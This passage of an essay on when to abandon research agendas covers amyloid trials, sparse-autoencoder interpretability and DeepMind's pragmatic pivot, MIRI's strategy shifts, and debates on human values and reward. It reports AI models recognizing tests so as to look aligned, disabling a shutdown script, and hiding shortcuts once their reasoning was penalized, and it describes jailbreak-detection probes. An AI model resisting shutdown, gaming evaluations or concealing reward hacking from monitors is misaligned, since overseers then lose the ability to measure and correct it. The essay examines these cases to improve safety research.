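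The percentages refer to an 18-point scale that combines memory, judgment and everyday functioning. In the lecanemab trial, patients on a placebo got worse by 1.66 points and treated patients by 1.21, a difference of 0.45. The newest failure is sabirnetug, which was designed to attack small, soluble clusters of amyloid that its developer considered more toxic than plaques. *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (Walters, 2026) reports that the developer ended the program in October 2026.

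Researchers disagree about what this means. In *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia*, Nonino, Minozzi and colleagues (2026) combined 17 trials with 20,342 participants. They called the effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial" and advised researchers to look for drugs that work in other ways. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported widespread objections, since 15 of the 17 trials had tested drugs that failed or were later withdrawn, and averaging two drugs that work with five that don't will make the whole class look weak.

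Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (*Letter to the editor*, 2026) made this objection on behalf of European nuclear medicine specialists, several of whom disclosed ties to the drugs' makers. Nonino and colleagues replied that each of the seven antibodies, considered separately, also fell below the accepted thresholds for a meaningful benefit. They also cited an analysis of 14 trials that found no clear relation between removing amyloid and protecting cognition.

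The thresholds are less decisive than they sound. Van Weehaeghe and colleagues mention one point on the 18-point scale as a meaningful change. The placebo patients in the lecanemab trial worsened by only 1.66 points in 18 months, so a drug would have had to prevent 60 percent of that decline to reach the threshold, and one that prevented half would have fallen short. Both sides agree that 18 months may be too short.

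Longer studies have no randomized comparison. In November 2026 Eisai and Biogen, which make lecanemab, announced that patients had declined 2.05 points less over five years than similar people in an outside study (EconoTimes, *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts*, 2026). Only 351 patients had stayed on the drug throughout, and people who are doing well are probably more likely to stay.

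Defenders of the hypothesis also argue that a drug has to remove nearly all the plaque. *Longitudinal clinical outcomes after amyloid clearance in aducanumab phase 3 studies* (Pang, Brothers and colleagues, 2026) found that 112 treated patients whose plaque fell below a diagnostic threshold declined less than 338 whose plaque did not. But the first group might have done better anyway, because they had much less plaque to begin with and 48 percent of them lacked a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, compared with 20 percent of the others.

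This looks like the patching that Lakatos warned about, but some of the patches have led to real predictions. After the first antibodies failed, defenders predicted that drugs that removed more plaque would slow the disease. Lecanemab and donanemab did slow it, but gantenerumab did not.

Targeting tau, the leading rival approach, has not done clearly better so far. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that diranersen, a drug that reduces tau, was associated with 38 percent less decline after 96 weeks at one dose. But the trial missed its main goal, and larger doses did not produce the larger effects that were expected.

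Asking whether the amyloid hypothesis is right or wrong hides how many separate claims it contains.

| Claim | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mutations in amyloid-related genes cause the inherited form | Established |
| They do so through amyloid | Likely, but some of them reduce the total amount of amyloid |
| Amyloid also starts the common form that begins in old age | Disputed |
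| Removing plaques slows decline once symptoms have begun | Supported for two drugs, by less than a third |
| Patients benefit enough to notice | Disputed |
| Removing plaques before symptoms begin prevents or delays them | Trials still running |

Yassine accepts the first claim but questions extending it to the common form. Nonino and colleagues' results bear on the fourth and fifth claims. Their advice to turn to other mechanisms makes sense for treating people who already have symptoms, but their review included no prevention trials. Eisai (2026), one of lecanemab's makers, was still running a prevention trial in July, and Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) describes a similar one for donanemab. A funder can reasonably stop paying for new plaque-removing drugs for patients with dementia and keep paying for these trials.

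### What famous stories leave out

False alarms rarely become famous or appear in books about scientific revolutions. In 2011, for example, physicists in Italy measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, which would have contradicted relativity. The measurement was wrong, mainly because a fiber-optic cable was badly connected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 research groups are working on the wrong problem, and that a persistent anomaly appears in 60 percent of those groups and 30 percent of the others. Then 18 groups with the wrong problem have an anomaly, and so do 21 groups with the right one. If every group with an anomaly gave up its problem, more than half would be making a mistake, even though the anomaly is twice as common when the problem is wrong. They would do better to treat the anomaly as a reason to run a test, especially one as quick and specific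 as Galle's night at the telescope.

Stories of persistence are a biased sample. Anyone whose agenda is failing can cite neural networks, which also once looked hopeless. But we remember neural networks because they recovered, and nobody keeps a list of the approaches that were rightly abandoned. A funder could get a better sample by taking every agenda it supported in one year, recording which warning signs each showed at the time, and checking five or ten years later which had made progress toward their goals.

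## Checking progress against the goal: the case of interpretability

A research group can test whether its internal metrics track progress toward its goal without waiting ten years. It can choose a task that bears on the goal, apply its method now, and see whether better scores on the metric lead to better results on the task. In 2025, researchers who study the insides of neural networks ran this kind of test on one of their most popular tools and found that a much simpler one performed better.

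Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behavior in terms of its internal computations. An AI system that hid its intentions could behave perfectly in every test, but someone able to read its computations might still discover those intentions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the goal to a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

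### How sparse autoencoders work

A language model turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, and transforms that list layer by layer. Models seem to store many more concepts than they have activations, so they can't give each concept its own activation. In a simplified example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", so someone who watches only neuron 1 can't tell a cat from a chair.

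A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder converts the activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, whose entries are called latents. There are often between 16,000 and a million of them, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any one token. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own fixed list of numbers and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of $x$. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, and people can identify the concept by reading the texts that activate the latent.

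A common version of the training minimizes

$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second counts the active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. Without the second term, the SAE could copy the activations almost perfectly by using thousands of latents at once, but the result would be no easier to understand than the original.

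Lowering one term usually raises the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SAE can copy some activations with an error of 4 using 20 latents, or with an error of 1 using 80. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are 6 and 9, so training favors 20 latents. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, the totals are 4.4 and 2.6, so training favors 80. Researchers therefore train SAEs at many values of $\lambda$ and plot the error against the number of active latents. A new design counts as progress if its curve is lower, meaning it copies more accurately with the same number of latents.

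This curve is an internal metric. Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so researchers can't check the latents against the truth and instead measure accuracy and sparsity. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that some latents fired on more than about a tenth of all tokens and often made no sense to people. The training did little to prevent this, because the second term depends only on how often latents fire on average. When the team added a penalty for very frequent latents, most of them disappeared, and latents overall were at least as easy to interpret as before. But the error at a given sparsity got slightly worse, so the change was a step backward if judged by the curve alone.

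### A test on disguised harmful requests

Smith and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether SAEs helped with a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a model, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick the model into complying. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely than an ordinary one to rely on accidental features of its training examples.

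The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The SAE probes did the same with a small number of latents. Both used activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model.

| | Training examples | Unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 4,046 | 3,850 |
| Jailbreaks added to harmful requests | Four, including role-play and a computer-generated string | Two others |
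| Harmless requests that contain harmful text | Count the words; ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals; list synonyms |

The harmless requests in the last row prevent a detector from succeeding just by looking for violent words.

The team scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. No single latent could fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fit it and did well on new examples of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar kinds, where the team had expected them to do best. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

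The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's copy of the activations instead of the originals. This lowered performance by only about 0.002 points on familiar test examples, but on unfamiliar ones it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. So the SAEs failed to copy information that hardly mattered on familiar examples but was useful on unfamiliar ones, which no one could have learned from the average copying error.

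It is less clear why the SAE probes did badly. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them in a garbled form, in which case better SAEs might help. Or harmful intent may have no simple parts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The SAEs did help the baseline a little. The team used one latent to discover that only the harmless training data contained questions, so they removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes.

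### The same comparison on 113 datasets

A method can do badly on a single task by chance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They imitated a practitioner who wants the best probe and doesn't care how it works. For each dataset, they tried five ordinary methods, picked the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates, so any improvement would show the benefit of having SAEs available.

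With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. The researchers had not expected much in such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, or mislabeling up to half the examples. SAEs did not improve the average result in any of these conditions. SAEs also did worse overall on eight datasets whose test examples were of a different kind from the training examples. One latent scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

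The study also shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent success. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine information from a whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues limited both the SAE probes and the baseline to the last token, the SAE probes did better on 2.2 percent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when only the SAE probes could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7 percent when the baseline also had a good way to combine tokens.

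The most direct check of the internal metric compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Much of the work on new designs aimed to copy a model's activations more accurately while using few latents at a time. If that had been the right thing to improve, probes built on the newer designs should have performed better. They did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

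Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies, so the two are not fully independent, but Nanda's team had invested heavily in SAEs and had good reason to hope for the opposite result. Kantamneni and colleagues found at least one exception, a latent that beat the baseline at judging sentences mislabeled in a grammar dataset. They also note that success at probing is still a proxy, since even the true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

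### A change of direction

After its own test and similar results elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team made SAEs a lower priority in March 2025. By July, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, the team's leader, Nanda, no longer expected to reverse-engineer models completely. In December the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which replaces that ambition with direct work on problems that matter for making AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

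Part of the reason for the change was that models had begun to deceive, cheat on tasks and recognize when they were being tested, so researchers could now study behavior they had previously only speculated about. The old approach also had problems. SAEs left errors that showed no sign of going away, and bigger SAEs kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its metrics without knowing whether SAEs were useful.

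The Google DeepMind team's leading example came from Anthropic. In alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one implying a test and one implying a real user, and calculated the difference between the activations the prompts produced. They then subtracted this difference from the model's activations as it worked, a technique called steering. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and the measured rate rose to roughly 8 percent. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although in 2024 the Google DeepMind team would have expected them to make such steering easier.

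The new approach starts with a theory of change, a chain of steps by which a result is supposed to advance the goal. The researchers use this to choose an intermediate aim, such as making future models behave the same whether or not someone is testing them. They can't try methods on future models, so they need a proxy task, an objective task they can test today. In this example, the task is to stop a current model from behaving differently when tested. Google DeepMind judges a proxy task by whether success would make the researchers believe they had come closer to the intermediate aim.

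They then start with the simplest methods. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved math problems after learning that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Researchers read its written reasoning rather than searching its activations for a survival instinct, which could have taken months. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Some other companies' models occasionally resisted even then, so confusion about priorities does not explain every case.

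Researchers can still follow their curiosity within a time limit, ideally two weeks. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm their findings. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once and then should try something else. The confirmation must not depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, labeling a latent "test recognition" is weaker evidence than showing that steering the latent changes the model's behavior.

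### Wrong metric, wrong tool or wrong problem

The metric failed because researchers could lower the error for a year without knowing how low it had to be or what they could do once it was low enough.

Whether SAEs failed depends on what they were used for. They did worse than simple methods when people already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but they were good at suggesting things nobody had thought to look for. For example, researchers used them to find that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. A group that had tested SAEs only on detection would have abandoned a useful method of discovery.

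The evidence that the problem was wrong is much weaker. Under the old framing, making AI safe requires nearly complete understanding of it. Poor results from SAEs can't refute this, because complete understanding might be necessary even if SAEs never provide it. Cases where partial understanding was enough, such as steering Sonnet 4.5, are stronger evidence. But a future model that hides its intentions may be harder to handle with so little understanding. Google DeepMind doesn't rule out that reverse engineering could succeed with more time, and calls it one bet among several. The team changed problems because it judged the old one too slow to solve and unnecessary, and it could be right even though no experiment has shown it.

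### Critics of the change

In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected that demanding a theory of change drives people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world. A comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier critique of the field, had made the same point using electricity and Galileo's astronomy. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied to the post with the story of Venetian glassmaking, which Bau thought went through a similar transformation in the seventeenth century.

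Famous discoveries are a biased sample, just as stories of persistence are, so they show only that strictly requiring a theory of change would sometimes have been a mistake. The best evidence for Ngo's view is in the post itself. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did that work, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. Researchers on another project he supervised spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found anything to test. Google DeepMind's own leading example is therefore better support for ending with a proxy task than for starting with one. The Google DeepMind team answers that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

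Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risk. Ngo then explained that he had aimed his harshest remarks at other parts of the field. He considers engineering without deeper understanding "getting lucky", and he wants methods that people can know in advance will work. So the two disagree about how far to trust a method that works for reasons nobody understands, and results about SAEs don't settle that. Wei Dai added that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

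Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the outcome entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, and he blamed the field's persistence partly on its admiration for a few prominent people. He deserves some credit for being publicly skeptical before the results came in. But no one could have predicted from general skepticism that SAEs would be outperformed at detection and do well at discovery, which a group needs to know when deciding what to keep.

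*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the pursuit of measurable results will crowd out understanding, because researchers would keep whatever beats the baseline, even if it explains nothing. Its example is a tool that puts a model's activations into words and may invent thoughts the model never had. This is a real danger, but a proxy task can also test understanding. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Even this task had a loophole, because the second group received a dataset with some obviously suspicious documents, so a clever text search could do much to reveal the goal.

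Others kept the original ambition. Days after the post, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. His group had trained small models with mostly zero weights so that people could trace their computations. The goal is still very far off. In January 2026, *AlgZoo* presented models that nobody had interpreted, even though they had fewer than 1,500 parameters, or adjustable numbers. The largest language models have many billions. But such tiny models make a good proxy task for reverse engineering, because researchers can hope to tell whether an explanation leaves anything out.

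### Scores that improved without the goal

*Balancing Rigor and Utility* welcomes the new approach but warns that the harder people optimize a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift from the goal. Goodhart's law describes this problem: a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it.

A score can also rise without anyone aiming for it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave each of many language models a single capability score based on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Many followed it closely, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A company could therefore raise its results on these tests just by building a more capable model. The pattern did not hold for every test, and more capable models did worse on a measure of dangerous knowledge.

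Such a correlation doesn't make a safety test invalid, since more capable models may really repeat fewer falsehoods. But we can't credit a safety agenda with an improvement that greater capability would have produced anyway. Ren and colleagues wanted safety research to measure things that don't simply improve with capability. Checking for that correlation became insufficient when models began to recognize tests. According to Google DeepMind, people had theorized about models recognizing tests for years but had seen hardly any examples before 2025.

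A simple model shows why a good result then becomes hard to interpret. Let $p$ be the rate of misaligned behavior when a model doesn't recognize a test, and let $r$ be the share of tests it recognizes. If it always behaves well in those, the measured rate is

$$m = (1 - r)\,p.$$

If $p$ is 8 percent, a model that recognizes three-quarters of the tests will have a measured rate of 2 percent, and one that recognizes all of them will have a measured rate of zero. Training that removed three-quarters of the bad behavior would also produce 2 percent. To distinguish recognition from real improvement, researchers have to measure recognition or change it, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. The 8 percent in that case may not be the true rate, because steering may have caused some of the misbehavior directly. Google DeepMind doubts that steering has this effect but recommends checking for it. One way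 to check would be to subtract other differences of the same size, unrelated to tests, and see whether misbehavior rises as much.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accident in one training run that offers a similar lesson. A penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone monitoring only the written reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model had largely stopped taking shortcuts. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

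Google's penalty was misplaced because it applied to the evidence that people can use to detect shortcuts. The office group would make the same mistake if it punished agents for every forbidden action they reported and then measured progress by counting the reports.

### Choosing and testing a proxy task

The following procedure draws on these cases. The office group can use it even though its goal is close at hand, because it can't run agents on a real company's computers every time it wants to test an idea.

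1. Choose a task whose success would matter to someone with no interest in the method. "Interpret instructions correctly" fails this test. "Work for a week in a simulated company without taking a forbidden action" passes, if the simulation includes the temptations and conflicts that caused the original incidents.

2. Write down what should happen before running anything. The prediction should say how much the proxy task will improve for a given rise in the internal metric, and which result would count against the method. Smith and colleagues could learn from their failure because they had expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

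3. Give the simplest methods the same effort as the favorite. The office group should try a clearer prompt and fewer passwords before it trains anything. It should also test whether adding its method to the best simple one helps, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

4. Compare several versions of the method that differ on the internal metric. The table gives invented results for the office group.

| Version | Instructions interpreted correctly | Forbidden actions in 1,000 simulated tasks |
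|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 9 |
| B | 70% | 8 |
| C | 80% | 10 |
| D | 90% | 8 |
| E | 95% | 9 |

The metric rises, but the number of forbidden actions doesn't fall. However, a count of 9 can easily vary by 3 through chance alone, so a real drop from 9 to 6 might not show up in 1,000 tasks. With 10,000 tasks per version, the same rates would give a drop from about 90 to 60, which would be much easier to distinguish from chance.

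5. Ask a colleague to raise the proxy score without helping the goal. An agent that refuses all work never does anything forbidden, so the group also has to count finished tasks. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could do perfectly on a test set and miss every strategic lie.

6. Keep a second measure that nobody trains on or selects for, and compare it with the first at regular intervals. The group could have people inspect a random sample of real computer logs each month. If forbidden actions fall in the simulation but not in the logs, the agents may have learned to recognize the simulation, or it may leave out whatever causes trouble in real offices.

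7. List how the systems that matter will differ from those in the test, and build some of the differences in. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that researchers can get secrets out of current models by writing the first words of their answers for them, but that smarter models may see through this. Researchers could tell a current model about the trick and check whether it still works.

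8. Set a date for deciding whether to go on, and discuss the results with someone outside the project. Two weeks suits experiments that take hours. If each training run takes a month, the group needs longer, but it should still choose the date before it starts. When the proxy and the second measure disagree, the group should repair or replace the proxy before it makes any further attempt to improve the score.

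## Alignment agendas whose problem changed or was disputed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team could test whether a simpler tool did better than its own. Researchers who worry about AI systems that don't exist yet rarely get such a clear answer. They have to judge from slow progress, arguments and forecasts whether to keep working on their problem, and afterwards they may disagree about what they gave up.

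### MIRI's changes of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. In 2014 it published an agenda on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goals, decisions and reasoning in an idealized agent. An AI acting in the real world would be part of the environment it reasons about, unlike a program playing a board game. It would be smaller than that environment, would have to reason about itself, and might contain parts that work against each other. MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical description of such an agent.

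MIRI's researchers did not expect the mathematics to show anyone directly how to build a safe AI. They were aiming for what Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called "deconfusion" in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares recalled that at ten he was muddled about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and that by twenty he had learned the concepts mathematicians had worked out since 1700. He thought people were still similarly muddled about what it means to "aim" an AI at a task, and he admitted that MIRI could not yet state the alignment problem precisely.

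MIRI set out to become less confused, and a group is unlikely to be wrong about being confused. The agenda's weak points are its assumptions, which go on the fourth line of the one-page form. MIRI assumed that enough of the confusion would clear up before AGI arrived, and that the people building AGI would use the result.

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of work alongside agent foundations. Its researchers would write software to test their intuitions. They would also look for an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustment of weights by which neural networks learn, because they wanted a method people could understand from the start. This changed MIRI's methods but not its problem, since Soares described the work as "tackling the same sort of problem" from new angles. He expected it to go faster because good engineers could contribute, whereas the older work needed an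 unusual kind of mathematician.

Soares acknowledged that progress was hard to measure. People had to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. It encouraged him that the work kept raising exciting new questions, and he wrote that nobody at MIRI expected it to end soon. But a supply of exciting questions is an internal metric too. MIRI also kept the technical details private, so outsiders could not check the work.

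Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. This is the difficulty Duhem described, and even Soares, who was best placed to resolve it, could not. But he also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. If a project will miss its deadline, that is reason enough to stop it, even if the group doesn't know which of the three explanations is true. Some colleagues still believed in the theory and tried to rescue it.

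MIRI continued to support agent foundations for a few more years. By early 2024 it had made policy and communications its priorities, and at the end of June the agent foundations team left to work independently. According to the newsletter *MIRI updates* (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that agent foundations research would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The newsletter still described the team's subject as one of the most crucial challenges people face.

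By MIRI's own account, it chose the right problem but worked on it too slowly. Two other statements suggest that lack of time was not the only obstacle. One newsletter reader asked why an organization that wanted a halt to AI development would not pay for the research that the halt was supposed to make time for. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, although he thought it good that the research existed. If time had been the only obstacle, a halt would have restored that hope. Soares and Yudkowsky had also come to believe that people should find ways to make themselves smarter before attempting technical alignment, which amounts to calling the problem too hard for the people available. Neither statement implies that understanding agents was the wrong thing to attempt.

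MIRI took up a different problem. MIRI (2025) reports a communications team of about seven people, a governance team working out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence, and only a small amount of alignment research. Its goal is still for humanity to survive the arrival of AI smarter than people, but the obstacle it now works on is the race to build such AI. The shift followed changes in two forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released in 2022 and 2023, were more capable than some at MIRI had expected, and the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI hoped to avoid solving the right problem too late, the error Raiffa joked about.

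Outsiders were skeptical before MIRI was, but mostly for a different reason. In 2018 Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would find the new research only of academic interest. MIRI's later pessimism doesn't prove them right, because research can be relevant and still too slow. In 2024 readers of the newsletter asked for a postmortem. A postmortem that showed which of Soares's three explanations was right would help other groups judge whether to try again. Without one, some people have taken MIRI's retreat as proof that all such research is hopeless, much as an earlier generation took *Perceptrons* as proof that neural network research was hopeless.

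### The dispute over specifying human values

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), your mother is in a burning building and you have a device that grants wishes. If you wish for her to be far from the building's center, the device might throw her out. If you add that she must survive, she may come out horribly burned. People value so many things that any short description of what they want leaves something out. In the part of its first technical agenda that *MIRI posts its technical research agenda* reproduces, MIRI concluded that AI systems would have to learn what to value because "beneficial behavior" is difficult to specify concretely.

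By 2023, language models could give a sensible answer when asked whether it is acceptable to throw someone's mother out of a building. Some people took this as a refutation of MIRI, whose staff replied that they had worried about whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would know them. In October 2023, Matthew Barnett, who did not work at MIRI, tried to state the disagreement more precisely in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, which presents his argument in five steps.

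1. People at MIRI used to describe two hard problems. One was to obtain an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would. The other was to get an AI to pursue whatever the function ranks highest.
2. The function had to match the judgment of ordinary people, not of ideal ones.
3. GPT-4 judges outcomes almost that well and reports its judgments when asked. It also usually does what users mean, even when they say something slightly different.
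4. So the first problem is easier than people at MIRI thought.
5. They should therefore consider alignment as a whole easier than they did.

The first step of Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values and providing a function that people can use to rank outcomes. An AI that understood human values perfectly might still lie about them or say nothing, so nobody could use it for that. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone at MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand them.

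He had good textual evidence for the first step. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the next year, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said the critical work was both learning the right objective and connecting it properly to the part of the system that chooses actions.

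In the discussion under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared the help that good predictions would give to the help that smooth ball bearings would give someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was refuting. Several other people then tried to explain what each side had meant.

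Another commenter disputed the fifth step, arguing that a programmer could give an AI an equally short instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, yet nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem. Barnett therefore needed to explain how developers would use GPT-4's judgments. One answer was that a language model built into an AI could follow the AI's whole train of thought at full speed, which a stranger on the phone could not. Another was that developers could make AI systems reason in text that people can read. Both are real uses, but they leave open how to make a system act on the judgments it receives.

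Turner, whose work on reward comes up below, challenged MIRI's premise instead. He asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and did not hold them, and what observation could tell the two apart. A commenter who shared MIRI's view replied that current models do care about our preferences, but that the problem is to make powerful ones care robustly, which means without competing aims, in unfamiliar situations, and under much stronger pressure to get results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without adding separate filters, which people can test.

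Some of the disagreement disappears when one asks how much GPT-4 should change anyone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gave the first problem a 50 percent chance of being solved and the second a 4 percent chance, and treated the two as independent. The chance of solving both was

$$0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02.$$

If GPT-4 shows that the first problem is effectively solved, the chance doubles to 4 percent. Barnett would be right that this person should update, but the situation would still look terrible, as MIRI says. For someone who began with 50 percent for each, the same news would raise the chance from 25 to 50 percent. Soares has said that most of the problem is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all, which puts him closer to the first person.

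We can't tell from old texts how much weight MIRI's staff gave to each part of the problem. A passage that Barnett quotes from MIRI's 2017 agenda supports both sides. In it, MIRI explains that an AI clever enough to figure out its operators' goals must also be built to pursue them, which is the point Yudkowsky and Soares insist on. MIRI then calls it implausible to write out those intentions in machine-readable form even for simple tasks, as Barnett insists. Yudkowsky regretted that nobody had predicted GPT-4, because if someone had, MIRI would have explained in advance how such a model fitted its views. He has since added a note to his 2007 essay saying that its example is not about AI at all, but one reviewer of the dispute found that claim implausible.

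MIRI should have written down in 2015 how much more optimistic it would be if a harmless AI could tell good outcomes from bad ones as well as an adult can. Because it didn't, people had to reconstruct the answer eight years later from essays written for other purposes. Seth Herd, who reviewed Barnett's post, called it extremely important but thought the discussion had essentially failed to make progress. Barnett agreed that he had been careless with his wording.

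Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people in science, and said that they had changed some of their models of AI. They revised their forecast of the order in which abilities arrive. This matters for choosing methods, because researchers can now use a system's grasp of language while they still control the system.

Barnett later restated his claim more simply. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected a general AI to take its instructions too literally and carry them to an extreme, and that language models usually don't. He is right, and it took an outsider to press the point. But MIRI had written about the problem of getting an AI to care before GPT-4 existed, so it did not add the problem in response to GPT-4. As with the Berkeley Model, good answers to moral questions can't show whether a model cares.

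### Reward and what trained systems pursue

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a number, the reward, for how well it did. Textbooks describe this as learning to maximize reward. Some researchers concluded that a very capable system would want reward for its own sake and might seize control of whatever issues it. Others looked for a reward that would be safe to maximize. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that both groups had misunderstood what reward does. He had believed the usual account himself while writing his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

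One simple method changes a network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The reward $R$ and the constant $\alpha$ determine how far they move. A high reward strengthens whatever computations led to the action. The formula does not require the network to represent $R$, let alone have it as a goal.

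Turner's example is a robot that learns to put trash in a can while a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. The reward strengthens the computations the robot was using at the time, which are presumably about where the trash is and how to grab it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it still has no reason to press the button, and some reason not to, because doing so could make it stop putting trash away.

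One objection is that training selects for systems that get high reward. Turner answered that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only for reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red one, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected our ancestors for spreading their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

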